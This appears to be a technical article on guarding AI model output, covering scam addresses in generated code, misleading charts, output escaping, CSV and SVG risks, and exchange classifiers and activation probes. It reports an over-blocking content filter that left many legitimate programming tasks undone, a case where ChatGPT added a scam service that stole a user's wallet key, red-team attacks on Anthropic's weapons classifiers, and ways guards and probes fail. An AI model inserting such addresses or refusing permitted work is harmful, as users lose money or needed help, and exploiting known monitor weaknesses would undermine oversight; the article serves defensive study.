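*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 8,187 pairs of real photographs and user queries. Human annotators rated each image, each text and each pair as safe, borderline or unsafe. Among the models with results broken down by type of pair, accuracy was about 90% when the image and text were both unsafe, but between about 20% and 55% when each was safe alone and the pair was unsafe. Random guessing among the three labels would give 33%.

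Poor image recognition doesn't fully explain this. In 34% of the errors on pairs, the model had labelled the image and the text correctly when given each separately. Its verdicts on pairs also followed its verdicts on the text more closely than those on the image. In a moderation service, a bland caption could therefore make a guard too lenient about the picture above it.

Telling models to consider the image, the text and then the combination raised GPT-4o's F1 score from 45.8 to 54.4, but changed the scores of three stronger models by a point or less. The best model in that experiment scored 65.3, compared with 91.0 for human annotators. Newer models may do better, although small guard models probably lag behind them.

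The models also tended to flag a pair whenever either part looked unsafe, even if the pair was educational. For example, they could wrongly flag a worksheet that asks for the date of a war photograph. These pairs were questions from users, so the rates may differ for illustrated pages written by a model.

### Misleading charts with true numbers

A chart can mislead even when it plots every value correctly. Suppose a bar chart shows that Amira missed five days of school and Daniel missed three. If the vertical axis starts at two instead of zero, her bar is three units high and his is one, so she seems to have missed three times as many days.

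A harm classifier isn't built to catch a misleading chart like this one, or a false caption. The chart looks like any other bar chart of absences, and whether it misleads depends on how the drawing relates to the data. A service would also normally redraw the chart or add a warning rather than block it. Some shortened axes are sensible, such as the temperature axis on a fever chart, which doesn't start at zero degrees.

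*Is this chart lying to me?* (Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for detecting misleading charts. It contains 2,604 real charts, about 69% of them misleading, and covers 12 faults, such as shortened axes, reversed axes and bars that don't match their labels. The models received a definition of each fault. GPT-4.1 detected 94.3% of the misleading charts, and 84.5% of its flags were correct.

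By those figures, GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged about 38% of the sound charts. If 50 of every 1,000 charts in a service were misleading, it would flag about 47 of them, along with some 365 sound ones. It was much worse at naming the faults than at detecting misleading charts, identifying exactly the right set of faults in 53.6% of the misleading charts.

Tonglet and colleagues also wrote a linter, a program that applies fixed rules to a chart's axes, to check for six of the 12 faults. On synthetic charts with exact axis data, it detected 52.2% of the misleading ones, and 99.7% of its flags were correct. On real charts, where another model had to extract the axis data from the image, it detected only 20.4% of the misleading ones, and 63.1% of its flags were correct, which is worse than flagging charts at random.

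A service that checks its own model's charts has the plotting code and can usually run it to get the exact axis data. It should therefore check for these six faults by applying the rules to that data instead of asking a model to examine the picture. Some other faults, such as an unsuitable axis range, need visual interpretation or knowledge of the subject, and the linter doesn't cover them.

A vision-language model can also be fooled by the chart it is supposed to check. Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Chart Deception in Vision-Language Models*, extended an earlier study, *The Perils of Chart Deception* (2025), by drawing 800 sets of data twice, once faithfully and once with a single misleading feature. They asked ten models the same question about both versions, with seven ordered answers, and no hint that anything might be wrong. Their score is the average increase in error:

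$$\text{Deception Score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(|M_i - G_i| - |O_i - G_i|\Big)$$

For each of the $N$ pairs, $G_i$ is the number of the correct answer, $O_i$ is the model's answer for the faithful chart and $M_i$ is its answer for the misleading one. If the correct answer is 6 and the model answers 6 for the faithful chart and 2 for the misleading one, that pair adds 4. Subtracting the error on the faithful chart removes mistakes the model would have made anyway.

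Reversed axes caused the most trouble, moving GPT-4o's answers an average of 1.97 steps further from the correct answer, compared with 0.18 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Changing a chart's width or height had little effect on most models. Mahbub and colleagues also had a model write down the chart's data, axes and scales before answering, which reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score from 0.099 to 0.024. A service with the plotting code and the register could supply those details directly, without the risk of extraction errors.

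None of these methods would catch the false caption in Daniel's workbook. Tonglet and colleagues left out deceptive titles and annotations because detecting them requires a very different approach. To catch Daniel's caption, the service would have to compare it with the absence figures.

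## Links, formulas and scripts that act when output is opened

Daniel's workbook contains the absence figures that contradict the false caption, but it doesn't show who controls the address behind the "Term dates" link. An address made up of the school's name and the word "calendar" could belong to the school or to someone who collects parents' passwords. A fraudster could also buy it later if the school lets its registration lapse.

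Some addresses contain hints of a scam, such as a misspelt brand name, and a large model may recognise a few well-known scams from its training data. But a link to term dates has a harmless tone and topic no matter who owns the address.

### How scam addresses get into generated code

*Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, ICML 2026) describes a case from November 2024 in which a user asked ChatGPT for a program to buy a cryptocurrency token. The first versions contained only legitimate components. The user then named a trading platform that had no official interface for programs, and ChatGPT added the address of a service that claimed to offer one. The program sent this service the private key to the user's wallet, which gives anyone who has it full control of the money. The program didn't work at first, so the user debugged it with ChatGPT over several rounds. The user lost about $2,500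 within 30 minutes of the program running successfully.

The scammers had published documentation for their fake service on several popular developer sites, in words that closely matched the user's request. ChatGPT had probably learned the address from such pages. An expert might have noticed the danger, because no legitimate service asks for a private key, but other scams are harder to spot.

To find out whether this was a rare accident, Chen and colleagues ran a large test:

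1. They took two databases of known scam sites, with 187,555 and 119,828 addresses, and found 28,570 pages whose text they could still retrieve.
2. Three language models read the visible text of each page and wrote programming requests related to it.
3. Four models that the paper dates to 2024 (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek V3) wrote programs for the resulting 265,114 requests.
4. Software extracted the addresses from each program and looked them up in three detection services. A program counted as malicious if any of the services flagged any of its addresses.

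On average, 4.24% of the programs contained a malicious address. The rate ranged from 3.19% to 5.94%, depending on which model wrote the requests and which wrote the programs.

Even 4.24% isn't an estimate for everyday programming. The models that wrote the requests were instructed to use specific keywords from each scam page, so that a model answering them would be likely to draw on that page. Some requests even named the scam site. Ordinary programmers probably make such requests much less often, but nobody seems to have measured how often.

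### Why 47.3% is not a rate for normal use

Chen and colleagues then built a harder test for newer models. All four of the earlier models had produced a malicious address for 3,150 of the requests, or about 1.2%. The researchers kept the 1,159 of these that didn't name a known scam site and a random 400 of the 1,991 that did. Three of the paper's authors reviewed each request independently, settled disagreements by majority vote, and removed requests for summaries or for help with manual tasks, such as opening an account. This left 1,377 requests, about half of them related to cryptocurrency and the rest to subjects such as online shopping and travel.

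The review confirmed that these were plausible programming tasks with no attempt to trick the model, but it didn't show how common such tasks are. The table gives the results for seven models from 2025.

| Model | Malicious programs, share of all 1,377 requests | Requests stopped by a content filter | Malicious programs, share of the 637 requests that every model completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 553 | 22.3% |
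| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 24 | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 115 | 41.4% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 18 | 45.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 1 | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 45.6% | 3 | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 47.3% | 12 | 49.1% |

Chen and colleagues chose these requests because all four earlier models had failed on them, so those models would have scored 100%. The researchers call the collection a stress test and warn against reading its results as rates for natural requests. The results therefore don't show that malicious addresses became ten times as common between 2024 and 2025, but they do show that the problem persisted in newer models, often on the same requests.

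When they ran GPT-4o on the 1,377 requests again in November 2025, its rate was 50.0%. They suggest that OpenAI may have updated the model. Chance may also explain part of the fall, because requests chosen because of one bad result will include some on which the model usually does better.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's low rate came largely from its content filter, which blocked 40% of the requests. On the 637 requests that every model completed, the rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 did not differ by a statistically significant amount. The filter kept many scam addresses from users but also left many programming tasks undone.

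### What guards and web search caught

Chen and colleagues also tested whether existing guards would catch the malicious programs from these seven models.

| Guard | Requests flagged, of 1,377 | Malicious programs flagged when checked alone | Malicious programs flagged when checked with the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 | 0 | 0.2% | Not tested |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 9 | 0% | 0.2% |
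| Llama Guard 3 | 88 | 8.4% | 15.0% |

The researchers added a category for the use of scam services to the Nemotron guard's policy. The guard flagged eight programs, all under "criminal planning" rather than the new category. The new category described what to look for, but the guard still couldn't identify which addresses belonged to scams.

The test included no programs with safe addresses, so it can't measure the false-positive rate. Llama Guard 3's 8.4% may be less useful than it looks, because the guard might flag a similar share of harmless cryptocurrency programs.

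In another experiment, GPT-4o could search the web and was told to check the addresses in its own code, returning only a warning if any were unsafe. The share of malicious programs fell from 50.0% to 29.4%, and GPT-4o returned a warning for 208 of the 1,377 requests. In many of the remaining failures, the search found nothing, the pages it found didn't clearly identify the scam, or GPT-4o ignored the evidence. Search results might also include the scammers' own documentation, because some scammers advertise widely.

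### Extracting addresses and looking them up

Chen and colleagues recommend a simpler remedy, in which software extracts every address from the model's finished answer and checks it against databases of malicious sites before the user receives anything. They knew of no production language model that did this. Some applications have a similar protection. Slack lists URL filtering against phishing among the guardrails for its AI features, separately from its content filters, and keeps it on when an administrator turns off the optional content filters. Slack gives no accuracy figures.

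The researchers did not measure how well this remedy works. They had used lookups to decide which programs were malicious, so the same lookups would catch all of those programs by definition, even if they missed other scam addresses. Comparing that 100% with Llama Guard 3's 8.4% would be unfair.

The extractor has to read the output's source, because the teacher may see only a link's text, "Term dates", and not its address. In a workbook, it needs to check links, formulas and the parts that define outside connections. In a program, it can read the strings, and running the program in a sandbox would reveal some of the addresses that the strings don't contain.

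The service must also decide how much of an address to look up. The four earlier models had 1,119 full malicious addresses in common, but 2,029 domains (the part of an address that names the site). Different models often wrote different addresses for the same scam service, so looking up only full addresses would miss some of them. Looking up the domain catches more, but it can block harmless pages on sites where thousands of unrelated people publish, so the service needs to look up the full address for those sites.

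### Late, missing and wrong listings

A database can list a scam site only after someone has found it, and Chen and colleagues identify this delay as the main cause of missed scam sites. For example, if a site operates for 20 days and enters the database on day 5, a quarter of lookups spread evenly over those 20 days would miss it. The delay starts again if the scammers move to a new domain, as the operators behind the November 2024 case did.

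The delay can matter even for addresses that a model memorised in training, which are usually at least several months old. Some of the sites in the study had probably been active for over a year without appearing in the databases the researchers started from. The researchers reported the unlisted sites they found, and a major database confirmed and added 62 of them.

Databases also differ in coverage. For requests that didn't mention a scam site, the models produced 1,853 malicious domains, of which 1,105 (60%) were missing from the two original databases. The three detection services flagged these missing domains, so relying on a single list could miss many scams already detected elsewhere. Many of the newly found addresses no longer worked when the researchers checked them later. Databases usually list only live sites, so a dead scam site may never be listed and could come back.

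Models can also invent web addresses. An invented address may be harmless while nobody owns it, but somebody could register it later. A service could treat unknown or very new domains as suspicious, although that would also affect a new school or a small business. For a register, the service could allow links only to the school's own site. A list this strict suits a narrow task but would make a research assistant almost useless.

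Wrong listings cause false alarms. For example, a database may keep listing a legitimate site after its owner has recovered it from a criminal. If a service flags a link when any of three databases lists it, it will catch more scams than with one database, but it will also repeat the mistakes of all three. It could instead block a link only when two databases list it, and show a warning when only one does.

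Checking links when the model finishes a workbook can't protect a teacher who opens it next term from links that have become unsafe since then. The service could route each link through its own server, which looks up the real address when somebody clicks. That reduces the problem, but the service then learns who clicks on what, and the links stop working if its server goes down.

### Displaying text instead of running it

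Lookups help with addresses that the user may want to visit. The service can often stop scripts and formulas from running, so it doesn't have to judge their content. OWASP publishes security guidance for software developers. Its *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* (2025) recommends treating a model like any other user and validating its output before other software receives it. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* lists improper output handling tenth in the 2026 edition, down from fifth in 2025.

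One method is escaping, which replaces characters that have a special meaning with codes that stand for the characters themselves. Suppose the model writes this in a web page:

```html
<script>updateTotals()</script>
```

After escaping, the source looks like this:

```html
&lt;script&gt;updateTotals()&lt;/script&gt;
```

The browser now shows the words and brackets instead of running `updateTotals`. If the software escapes the text correctly for that place in the page, the script can't run there, whatever it was meant to do. But escaping doesn't change offensive wording, so a sentence that calls Daniel a dimwit still reads the same.

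The right form of escaping depends on where the text will go. OWASP gives HTML encoding for web content and SQL escaping for database queries as examples. For databases, it also recommends parameterised queries, in which the application writes the command and sends the values separately. If the model supplies the name "O'Brien", the database treats the apostrophe as part of the name, not the command. Parameterised queries don't help when the model writes the whole query, because it can write one that deletes every table. The service therefore also has to restrict which commands the database will accept from the model.

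Escaping a whole web page would show the teacher raw markup instead of a table, headings and working links. A sanitiser preserves more of the page by parsing the markup and keeping only the elements and attributes on a permitted list. Headings and tables remain, but scripts and instructions that run on a click are removed, so any menus, sorting buttons or quizzes that depend on them are lost. Sanitising gives a weaker guarantee than escaping because it relies on the sanitiser and the browser parsing the markup in the same way. When they don't, markup that the sanitiser left in may run as code.

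### Restricting outside requests

A page can contact an outside server without running a script. If it contains a picture from another site, the browser requests that picture as soon as the page opens, and the request reveals that someone has opened the page. The picture's address can also carry information, though a text guard would detect only a long address. OWASP describes a summariser that reads a web page containing hidden instructions, then sends private material from the user's conversation to an outside server.

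OWASP recommends a strict content security policy, which is a set of rules telling the browser what a page may load and run. This one suits the register:

```
default-src 'none'; img-src 'self'; style-src 'self'
```

The first rule blocks scripts, outside data and most other resources. The other two allow pictures and style sheets from the service's own site. A browser that enforces this policy won't load a picture from anywhere else, so the service doesn't need to know whether another site is malicious. The teacher also loses outside maps, videos and live data, even harmless ones.

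The policy doesn't cover ordinary links, so the service still has to look up the address behind "Term dates". If the teacher saves the page, the copy may also open without the policy, because servers usually send the policy separately from the page. The service can avoid this by putting the policy in the page's own markup.

### Writing spreadsheet entries as values

When a spreadsheet program opens a CSV file, it interprets each entry as text, a number or a formula. OWASP's *CSV Injection* warns that Excel and LibreOffice Calc treat any entry starting with an equals sign as a formula. It also lists the plus sign, minus sign, at sign, tab and carriage return as risky first characters. Y-Security's *Testing for CSV Injection* (2026) adds line feeds and the wider versions of these symbols used in some East Asian text.

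To make spreadsheet programs read an entry as text, OWASP suggests putting an apostrophe in front of it, doubling any quotation marks inside it, and wrapping the result in quotation marks. The formula for Daniel's attendance comment would change from the first line to the second:

```
=IF(B3<5,"Good attendance","Must try harder")
"'=IF(B3<5,""Good attendance"",""Must try harder"")"
```

The outer quotation marks are needed because the formula contains commas. Without them, the spreadsheet program could split the entry at a comma and treat the rest as a new cell, which might start with a risky character. The teacher now sees the text of the formula instead of "Good attendance".

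Adding apostrophes can also make sums wrong. Suppose a column shows how each pupil's absences have changed since last term, with the entries 3, −2 and 1, which add up to 2. OWASP's instruction applies to every entry, so all three numbers become text, and a sum that ignores text gives 0. Nadel's *Remediating CSV Injection Attacks in ColdFusion* describes a version that adds the apostrophe only to entries with a risky first character. Only the −2 then becomes text, and the sum is 4. This version changes fewer entries, but its error is harder to notice. The software can avoid both errors by leaving an entry unchanged if the whole entry is a plain number.

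OWASP calls this problem difficult to mitigate. Y-Security advises testers to save the file in Excel and reopen it, because Excel may have removed some of the protective characters.

Workbook files are more reliable because they can record whether a cell contains text or a formula, but the software that writes the file still has to set the cell type correctly. Openpyxl, for example, treats a string that starts with an equals sign as a formula unless the programmer specifies otherwise.

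The service can also calculate the workbook on an isolated machine and save only the results. Daniel's cell then contains "Good attendance", and no formula remains to contact an outside address. But if the teacher later changes Daniel's absences from 3 to 6, the comment won't update. This hardly matters in a printed report, but in a budget or a register it removes much of the reason for using a spreadsheet.

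A compromise is to keep formulas that use only permitted functions, such as `SUM`, `IF` and `AVERAGE`, and replace the rest with their results. `HYPERLINK`, which MITRE uses to illustrate the risk of formulas in CSV files, would go through an address lookup first. Macros need a separate decision. Excel's ordinary `.xlsx` format can't contain them, so saving the register in that format would remove `UpdateTotals` without anyone having to work out that it falsifies Daniel's record, but it would also remove any useful macros.

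### Showing SVG as an image

SVG files can contain scripts, links and references to outside files as well as shapes. A browser can turn these features off depending on how a page includes the drawing. W3C's *Conformance Criteria*, a chapter of the SVG 2 specification, defines five modes that differ in which features are allowed.

| Mode | Scripts | Outside files | Animation | Clicks and other interaction |
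|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic interactive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Animated | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Secure animated | No | No | Yes | No |
| Static | No | Yes | No | No |
| Secure static | No | No | No | No |

When a web page includes an SVG drawing through HTML's `img` element, W3C expects the browser to use secure animated mode. In that mode the browser doesn't run scripts, so the service doesn't have to find and remove them. Browser developers can check this with a shared test, Chenney's *SVG used as an image does not execute any script*, which loads a drawing containing a script and compares the result with a reference picture.

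This mode also makes the image check on a rendered page more reliable. With outside files turned off, nobody can swap part of the drawing after the guard has approved it. The drawing can still change through animation unless the service converts it to a fixed picture. Neither step removes insulting content, such as the donkey beside Daniel's name.

A drawing shown as an image can't have clickable parts or load fonts or photographs from other sites. Wagner objected to this loss of interaction in a Chromium mailing list discussion, *Guidance on save vs dangerous SVG tags/attributes* (2019). Another participant replied that keeping links would require a sanitiser with a list of permitted features, and called that a very difficult problem because XML is so complex.

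The protection also depends on where the user opens the file. W3C expects a program that opens an SVG file directly to use the fullest mode it supports. A drawing that can't run scripts in the chat window may therefore run them when the teacher downloads it and opens it in a browser. The service should remove scripts from the downloaded copy or offer an ordinary picture instead.

Users sometimes want active content. A teacher might ask for a quiz for class 7B that marks answers as pupils click. The service can show the quiz in a sandboxed frame, which the browser isolates from the rest of the page. A frame with all the restrictions on, as in one of W3C's examples, disables scripts and would break the quiz. The service can instead allow scripts but keep the frame isolated, and use a content security policy to block outside connections. The quiz then works and can't read the teacher's conversation,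 but its script can still show an insult after a pupil clicks.

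## Judging output together with the request

Some output means little until someone reads it beside the request. Many schools keep a numbered bank of comments for reports. Suppose the teacher of class 7B pastes the school's bank into the chat and asks for a table with one comment number for each pupil. The model replies:

| Pupil | Comment |
|---|---|
| Amira Khan | 4 |
| Daniel Roe | 17 |

A guard that receives only the table has just two names and two numbers to judge. If a colleague has added "Dimwit" to the comment bank as comment 17, assigning that comment to Daniel insults him, but the word appears only in the request.

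A program fragment can have the same problem. The teacher might paste in the earlier `update_totals` program with one line missing, and the model's whole reply could be `pupil.absent += 1`. Only the request contains the condition that singles out Daniel. The request can also show that a reply that looks bad is acceptable, such as a list of insults to block in the class chat.

A check on the reply alone can miss disguised output because it lacks the information supplied in the request. An exchange classifier judges the reply together with the request, which closes part of this gap.

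### What the reply adds, and what the request adds

Checking only the request doesn't work well either, since one model may refuse a request that another answers. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on 6,000 prompts and used another model to label the replies. Of these prompts, 509 got a harmful reply from at least one model, but only 18 got one from all seven.

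Five classifiers then received either the prompt alone or the prompt with the reply. Their scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the share of flags that are correct at each level of recall. Guessing would score about 0.04. Adding the reply raised four classifiers' scores from 0.38–0.51 to 0.65–0.71, and Llama Guard 3's from 0.052 to 0.885. All five had been trained on prompts with replies, so withholding the reply put them at a disadvantage, and Llama Guard 3's jump probably overstates the value of the reply.

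That experiment can't show what the request adds, because no classifier received the reply alone. In the scam-address test, Llama Guard 3 flagged nearly twice as many malicious programs when it also received the request, but it may have flagged more harmless programs too.

### Anthropic's exchange classifier

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has paid people to attack both kinds of check. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier design, in which a model generates training examples from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content. One classifier checks the request. A second checks the reply token by token, without receiving the request, and stops the reply when the score passes a threshold. To cover that weakness, Sharma and colleagues trained the first classifier to block requests for output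 that can be understood only alongside the request.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one exchange classifier. It rates the request, then rates the reply after each new batch of tokens, each time with the whole conversation so far as input. It needed no special training because the existing input classifier also worked on exchanges.

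The testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table includes two later systems, explained in the next part.

| System | Model it guarded | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Live traffic refused |
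|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Testers found less than half as many vulnerabilities per query in the exchange classifier as in the earlier design, but the counts are small. At the earlier design's rate, they would have found about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries instead of two. If the two designs were equally strong and each discovery were independent, a result at least this favourable would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The testers' hours also suggest that the exchange classifier is stronger. Four attacks on the earlier design worked on all eight questions and took an average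 of 27 hours to find, by the testers' own estimates. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours.

The two systems also guarded different models. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this affected the comparison much, because the earlier work had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. The difference in classifier size may matter more. The exchange classifier is a larger model than the earlier output classifier, which is why it costs 50% more to run. Part of the improvement could therefore come from using a better model rather than from showing it the request. Running the larger model on the same replies with and without the requests would separate the two effects.

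It's also unclear how far the result extends beyond weapons, because a dangerous answer to a CBRN question needs many correct details, while an insult to Daniel needs only one word or number. Anthropic also ran the tests itself. Outside bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute, attacked various versions of the system, but Cunningham and colleagues give no separate figures for these attacks.

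### A cheaper check in front

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built to reduce compute. A classifier about a third the size of the main one checks every exchange and passes roughly 10% of traffic to the main classifier. A flag from the small classifier leads to a second check rather than a refusal, so the service can set the small classifier's threshold low and accept many false alarms.

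The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier alone. Much of that saving came from newer models and faster software, which by themselves cut the main classifier's compute to a third. Testers found vulnerabilities at almost the same rate as before. Expert testers outside the bounty programme also found attacks that worked on all the questions, but this took automated tools and a lot of effort.

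The final system replaces the small classifier with an activation probe, which takes almost no compute to run. For exchanges the probe escalates, the final score is a weighted average, 55% from the probe and 45% from the main classifier. Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on live traffic for a month. Out of every 100,000 exchanges, the probe escalated about 5,500 and the system flagged about 50.

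Anthropic's summary gives 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused and doesn't separate correct flags from false positives. Nearly all traffic is presumably harmless, so the false-positive rate can't be much higher than 0.05%. The figure doesn't measure misses.

Anthropic says the refusal rate fell 87% from the original classifiers' 0.38%. The separate classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues built for comparison refused 0.073%, and measured against those, the drop is about a third. The low rate also depends on the subject, because very few ordinary requests resemble a question about nerve agents. A classifier for harassment would face far more borderline cases.

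### How an activation probe works

As a language model processes each token, every layer of the model produces a list of numbers called activations. The model needs these numbers to choose the next token, so a probe can reuse them instead of processing the text again. For each token $t$, the probe calculates a score $z_t$ and a probability $p_t$:

$$z_t = W^{\top}\psi_t + b, \qquad p_t = \sigma(z_t)$$

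Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations from all the layers at token $t$. $W$ is a list of weights of the same length, $b$ is a constant, and both are learned in training. The product $W^{\top}\psi_t$ multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results. As in ResponseGuard, $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability, in this case the probability that the exchange is harmful. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this calculation takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion.

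A single token can get a high score by accident, so the training procedure averages the scores over a window of $M$ tokens:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

The index $k$ counts back from the current token, and $M$ is 16. Suppose a probe for insults flags a reply when the average score rises above 0, or a probability of 50%. The model is writing a code block, and most of its tokens score −3. The last 16 tokens have the following scores in these invented cases.

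| Scores of the last 16 tokens | Average | Probability | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen at −3, one at 9 | −2.25 | 10% | No |
| Seven at −3, nine at 2 | −0.19 | 45% | No |
| Six at −3, ten at 2 | 0.13 | 53% | Yes |
| All sixteen at 2 | 2 | 88% | Yes |

The first row could be a program that "kills" a stuck process. Without averaging, that one token would have a probability above 99.9% and would stop the reply. The other rows could be a long comment that mocks Daniel, with no token scoring near 9. The probe flags the comment at the tenth token.

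Averaging token scores over a window suits harm that takes many tokens to write, such as detailed instructions. It would work poorly on a table whose only harmful content is "dimwit" in one cell, because the low scores of the surrounding cells would bring down the average. It also wouldn't prevent a false alarm on a chat filter's list of forty insults, because the scores would stay high throughout the list. In live use, the probe replaces the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, since this requires storing only one number between tokens.

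### Training with one label per exchange

Each training exchange has a single label for the whole text, but a harmful reply often starts harmlessly. If training penalised every token equally, the probe would learn to raise its score during harmless openings that happen to come before harmful text. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the penalty at each position:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=M}^{T} w_t\,\ell\big(y,\sigma(\bar{z}_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s=M}^{T} e^{\bar{z}_s/\tau}}$$

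$\mathcal{L}$ is the total penalty that training is meant to reduce, and $T$ is the number of tokens in the exchange. The label $y$ is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. The function $\ell$ is cross-entropy, which grows as the predicted probability moves away from the label. The weight $w_t$ depends on how the average score at token $t$ compares with the scores at all positions $s$ in the exchange. A smaller $\tau$ concentrates the weight on the highest scores, and the paper sets $\tau$ to 1.

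If a harmful exchange had only two positions, with average scores of −3 and 2, the first would get 0.7% of the weight and the second 99.3%. The probe can then give the harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, most of the weight falls on whichever passage the probe wrongly scores highest, so training strongly penalizes false alarms. This matches how the service uses the probe, because a single flag is enough to stop a reply.

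Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. Averaging and weighting each lowered the attack success rate, and using both lowered it most, to about 1.4%. That rate was close to that of a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the probe with the classifier worked better than either alone, since their errors overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers. The researchers chose the mix that did best on the same test data, so the combined result may be slightly overstated.

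### Whether probes depend less on format

To put 17 in Daniel's row, the model has to match him with a comment in the bank. Its activations may therefore contain information about the comment's meaning, while the table contains only the number. If so, a probe might give similar scores whether the model writes a table, JSON or a program. Anthropic argues more generally that a model's internal states are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its final output. But Cunningham and colleagues didn't compare formats, and three studies of probes on user prompts give reasons for doubt.

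*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026), a paper from the security vendor Zenity, tested how typing errors affect probes that detect malicious prompts. A probe that used only the last token's activations detected 97.4% of malicious prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%, but 85.4% after about three ordinary typing errors were added to each prompt. A probe that averaged over the last 16 tokens lost less than one percentage point with the same change, but 4.5 points when every second word contained an error. Turning a table into JSON changes tokens throughout the text, so it probably resembles putting errors in every second word more than adding three to a prompt.

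Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes for detecting requests related to cyberattacks in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, and Google has since deployed probes based on this work. A simple probe that averaged its scores over the entire prompt missed 99% of the attacks placed in very long prompts, because of the same dilution that lowers guards' recall in long text. Taking the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens reduced the misses to 3%. But this better probe was more sensitive to changes in an attack's form than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified the text of the same prompts. Both missed 9% of short, direct attacks, but the probe missed 42% of attacks that a model had rewritten as stories, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

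*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compared 38 ways of reading activations in 15 models, using reworded prompts. At the end of the user's instruction, the standard probes detected harm about as well as text-only classifiers trained on the same examples. Probes did better just before the reply, where they detected 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the models' own refusals at the same false-alarm rate. But this gain tracked each model's decision to refuse, so such a probe would tend to fail when the model itself fails.

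A probe that follows the reply as the model writes it has more information than one that stops at the prompt, so it may perform better. A paired format test on the model's replies would show whether it does.

### When extra context misleads

Giving a guard more context can also make its verdicts worse. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) studied services that look up documents and add them to the user's question before the model answers. The researchers added five Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful questions and collected replies from eight models. Five guards then judged every reply twice, once with the original question alone and once with the passages included.

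The reply was the same both times, but the verdict changed in 8.4% of cases on average, and in about 15% for gpt-oss-20b. People checked 150 of these changes and found that 64% had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In a larger sample that also covered replies to harmless questions, slightly under half of the changes went from "safe" to "unsafe", so the passages caused false alarms as well as misses.

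When the guards judged questions without replies, the changes had a clearer direction, as the passages made guards more likely to call both harmful and harmless questions safe. She and colleagues suggest that guards may associate encyclopaedic text with safe content. If so, a long, harmless attachment could make a guard more lenient about the accompanying request.

A single passage was enough to cause most of the changes. Random passages caused nearly as many changes as relevant ones, which suggests that the presence of extra text affected the guards more than its subject did. Telling the guards to ignore the passages made their verdicts on replies somewhat more stable. Making gpt-oss-120b reason for longer reduced its rate of changes by only about 1.5 percentage points.

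These results are compatible with Anthropic's if what matters is whether the extra text explains the reply. A guard needs the comment bank to know what 17 means in Daniel's row, but a Wikipedia passage about schools doesn't help with that. A service could give the guard only the material that the reply depends on, but it would need a reliable way to identify that material. If the teacher attached the comment bank as a document instead of pasting it in, a guard instructed to ignore documents would miss the only place where "Dimwit" appears.

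### Meaning added after the conversation

Sometimes the conversation doesn't explain what the numbers mean. The school may keep its comment bank in its report-writing software, and the teacher may ask the model only to arrange a list of numbers. When the teacher imports the table, the software replaces 17 with "Dimwit" and prints it in Daniel's report. The word was never in the request or the reply, so no exchange classifier or probe could have connected it with the number.

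Cunningham and colleagues scored attacks by the text of the model's replies, which makes sense for written instructions about weapons. Their tests can't measure harm that appears only when a user edits a file, runs it or combines it with other data.

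## Combining the checks in a working service

No single check covers everything that can go wrong in Daniel's workbook, so developers have to combine several. Most will start with the moderation service that comes with their model.

### What the suppliers document

Suppliers revise their guides without notice and rarely date them, so this table gives the month of each version.

| Supplier | Version | Accepts | Coverage of code | Who acts on the result |
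|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | November 2026 | Text, images up to 20 MB | Inputs that a model sends to tools | The developer's application |
| Amazon | January to May 2026 | Text, PNG and JPEG images | Comments, names and strings, in the Standard tier | The service, which can block content or mask personal data |
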